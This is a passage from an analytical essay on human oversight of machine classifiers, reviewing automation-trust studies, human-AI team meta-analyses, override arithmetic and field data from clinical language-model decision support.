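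This weakens the older remedies that get people to look more often. Glancing at a wrong label doesn't reveal the error unless the person judges the case again from scratch, which takes much longer than reading a gauge. For the same reason, detection rates from the simulators probably overstate how often people would catch a classifier's errors.

### What operators can know about a system's limits

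The British inquiry could identify exactly which Patriot criteria were too broad because engineers had written the criteria down. With a learned classifier, an organisation has to find the limits by measuring errors. It can tell operators, for example, that the classifier is wrong on 20% of scans from one scanner, but it can't measure errors on a kind of case that nobody has collected yet. Advice to train people on a system's limits therefore applies only to known kinds of case.

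*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports a study of railway signallers who worked with Automated Route Setting, a system that sets the routes for timetabled trains on parts of the British railway. Signallers monitor it and set a route themselves when they expect it to choose badly. An observer recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing, over 24 sessions of 90 minutes with 21 signallers. On average they spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. These shares varied widely, even between people at the same workstation at the same time of day.

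In laboratory studies, people's trust in automation depends mainly on how reliable and competent it is, and they use it only as far as they trust it. The signallers partly fitted this pattern, since those who intervened least reported the most trust. But they differed most clearly from those who intervened most in feeling that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and they did not rate its competence any higher. The time signallers spent monitoring had no detectable relation to their trust.

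The study can't show that reliability matters less in general. Everyone used the same dependable system, so differences in reliability could explain little of the variation between people. The groups were also small, with five to eight signallers in each. Balfe and colleagues compared answers to 19 statements across three activities. Nine of these 57 comparisons looked significant, and about three would be expected to by chance. Understanding the system may not make people more watchful, because signallers who found it easy to understand also spent more time on other things.

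Signallers agreed that the system did well in normal running and badly during disruption, which gave them a simple rule for when to step in. People supervising classifiers rarely have such a rule. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes TRACE, a system that partly avoids this problem. A language model extracts the symptoms from a patient's message, and written rules then decide whether the case is an emergency. Its designers chose not to train a model on the whole task because the medical team could not read or edit a policy stored in a model's weights. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the system went live in June 2026. They can state the limits of the rules in advance, but not those of the model that extracts the symptoms.

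### What an update changes

Endsley warns that learned systems change over time, so people's understanding of them goes out of date without their noticing. This is less of a problem for the many classifiers that don't learn while in use. These change only when the organisation installs a new version, and it can tell operators when it does.

The timing of an update is easier to manage than its content. Suppose a new version makes 400 errors a day instead of 500, but 150 of the 400 are on cases the old version got right. Experienced operators will look for errors in the wrong places, even though accuracy has improved. Experience teaches people when to trust a system, but this finding applies less with every update unless the organisation shows operators the cases on which the two versions differ.

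### Whether people and classifiers make the same mistakes

A second check catches most errors only if whatever misled the first checker doesn't also mislead the second. If Central Command's account of the F/A-18 is right, people at three posts made the same mistake, probably because they relied on the same false track. If they did, two of the three posts added little protection.

Learned classifiers often fail this condition, since people and models tend to find the same images hard. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a further problem, correlation neglect, in which people treat a machine's advice as separate evidence even though it rests on information they have already used. Suppose a moderator with no initial view reads a post and thinks it 80% likely to break a rule, and the classifier also gives 80%. Each judgment amounts to odds of 4 to 1, so if the two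 had independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same words in the post, the probability would still be 80%, and a moderator who felt 94% sure would have counted the same evidence twice.

Findings about the value of a second check therefore weaken when the reviewer sees only what the classifier saw.

### Time and training

Research on driving and air defence covers decisions made in seconds or minutes. Its finding that people take over too slowly matters much less where items can wait in a queue, though it still applies to card payments that need an immediate answer. The finding that people lose understanding after months of approving a machine's answers also applies to classifiers, because that loss doesn't depend on how quickly each decision must be made. Having more time helps only if the organisation uses it. The Patriot crew that shot down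 the Tornado would have done best to wait, but their training pushed them to act quickly.

Laboratory experiments may overstate losses, because students may do worse than trained staff would. But the Patriot crews were professionals, and Hawley thinks their training had made them as brittle as the software. They practised set drills until they could pass a certification, and crews in later tests still made similar mistakes when events didn't go as rehearsed. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A bank or platform runs the equivalent risk if it trains reviewers thoroughly in the policy but never shows them the classifier's typical errors.

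### When the classifier is more accurate than its operator

Much of the older work assumes that an attentive person would get the answer right. This assumption is often false for learned classifiers, and its failure affects which findings still apply more than the failure of any other assumption does.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

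The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy on two of its tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
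| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The results are therefore strong evidence about AI advice but weak evidence about referral, where each case goes to either the person or the AI. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

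Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update the evidence for generative AI with 420 papers and reach much the same result. Combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between them was associated with better results. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate what trained staff would gain. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with AI alone rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results.

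### Why many overrides do harm

Simple arithmetic shows why a weaker supervisor causes losses. Suppose there are two possible answers, the supervisor is right in 90% of cases, and the supervisor's errors are independent of the classifier's.

| Classifier's accuracy | Cases where the two disagree | Disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |
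| 98% | 12% | 16% |
| 99.5% | 10% | 4% |

If a person who is 90% accurate overrode a 98% accurate classifier at every disagreement, they would make more than five harmful changes for each useful one, and accuracy would fall to 90%. If the person was also wrong on half of the classifier's mistakes, they would be right in only 10% of disagreements, compared with 16% if the two made errors independently. The direction of the override also matters. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 unnecessary recalls, a radiologist with a 16% chance of being right should still overrule a classifier that marks the scan as clear.

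Referral avoids many of these losses because people never see the cases where the classifier is confident. But as the classifier improves, fewer cases are worth referring. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on every kind of case, the classifier should refer only cases where its confidence is 90% or less. An upgrade might cut these from 1,000 a day to 100, and the remaining 100 will tend to be hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model was right on only 46 of the 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on those 46. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, where people most needed to do better than it, the gain was 5 points and could have been due to chance.

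A better classifier reverses the older assumption that intervening helps. It also strengthens the findings that depend on errors being rare, because reviewers see fewer errors, get less practice and have less reason to check. Hawley calls automation that still needs people at critical moments, but leaves them badly placed to act, a "dangerous middle ground".

People who see the machine's advice may also resist it too much. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared showing people the AI's advice with having a second person, judging independently, settle any disagreement between the first person and the AI.

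| When the AI disagreed with the first person | AI as adviser | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 80% | 47% |

By these figures, the tiebreaker is the better choice when there are two possible answers and the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the table of disagreements above, a classifier as accurate as the person already passes this threshold. However, the tiebreaker requires a second judgement on every disputed case and gives less protection when the AI is wrong.

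Some people can outperform an algorithm even when the average person does not. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges may have been better at picking out what mattered from the additional information they had. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

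People can sometimes improve a team's accuracy even when they are less accurate than the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering quiz questions alone were right just over a third of the time. Teams of people and AI systems were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the three-quarters they would have reached by always picking the best AI for each question. Answering quiz questions in a team differs from reviewing a classifier's labels, but the result is a clear exception to the pattern in the meta-analyses.

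### How often people override language models

Field data from 2026 are sparse, and the published figures measure different things. In the Indian triage service, of the cases TRACE flagged, nurses marked 17.8% as over-escalations. They reported no increase in missed emergencies, but this is weaker evidence, because nurses may never learn about an emergency the system didn't flag.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 randomised trial, examined 1,000 red alerts, which a language model raised when it classified something in a clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An expert panel rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In at least 484 of those 716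 cases, the clinician had followed the advice at least in part, so ignoring the model can't explain all the unjustified decisions.

An earlier evaluation of 16 Kenyan clinics shows the opposite danger, that clinicians let harmful advice through. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in 2024 clinicians left their notes unchanged after the model gave advice in 62% of 1,469 encounters. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations, more than half, still appeared in the final record.

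Both systems give advice on treatment, so they are only a rough guide to classifiers that assign labels. *Common to Whom?* (2026) is closer in form, but it is a research project rather than a deployment. Its annotators overrode GPT-4o's preliminary labels in 7.6% to 28.9% of cases, depending on the type of comparison.

An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing who was right. In the table of disagreements, a 90% accurate reviewer disagrees with a 98% accurate classifier on 12% of cases and with a 95% accurate one on 14%. An organisation that saw its override rate rise from 12% to 14% could not tell whether the classifier or the reviewers had got worse without rechecking a sample of overrides.

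### What the operator is then for

The most dated part of Endsley's 2023 argument is its first irony, that AI is still not very intelligent, so people will have to make up for what it lacks. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, reviewers rated Kenyan clinicians' answers at 2.86 on average for agreement with medical guidelines, while the language models scored between 4.25 and 4.72. Written cases favour systems that write thorough answers, and in practice a clinician can also examine the patient. Still, a hospital can't assume that the person checking a model would have given a better answer.

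If the operator is less accurate on average than the classifier, asking them to approve every decision is likely to do harm. Operators are more useful where they have or can get information the classifier lacks. A fraud analyst can phone the customer, and a moderator may know that the platform changed a rule yesterday. The clinicians who write rules for TRACE also exercise control, though over the policy rather than individual cases.

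Operators can still audit a classifier that outperforms them, but the organisation has to look at changes in the measured accuracy rather than its level. Under the same assumptions as before, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would measure a 98% accurate classifier at about 88%, because most of the apparent errors would be the reviewer's own. If the classifier's true accuracy then fell to 95%, the audit would show about 86%. Both measurements are far too low, but they show most of the drop as long as the reviewer's accuracy stays the same.

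Better labels reduce the problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared reviewers' labels with labels settled by experts under two content policies. A majority vote of three trained reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer, while a vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 points lower than the single reviewer. An organisation could have one person audit the whole sample and send only the disagreements to a panel.

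The case for a takeover changes too, because people may still make more errors than a classifier that has seriously failed. If people are right 90% of the time and the classifier is normally right 98% of the time, handing people the whole task makes sense only once the classifier's error rate has risen about fivefold, assuming all errors are equally bad. A fall to 94% triples the classifier's errors, but people would still make more. The organisation should therefore compare the classifier's current accuracy with its own staff's accuracy on the same stream, which it can know only if staff regularly decide some ordinary cases unaided.
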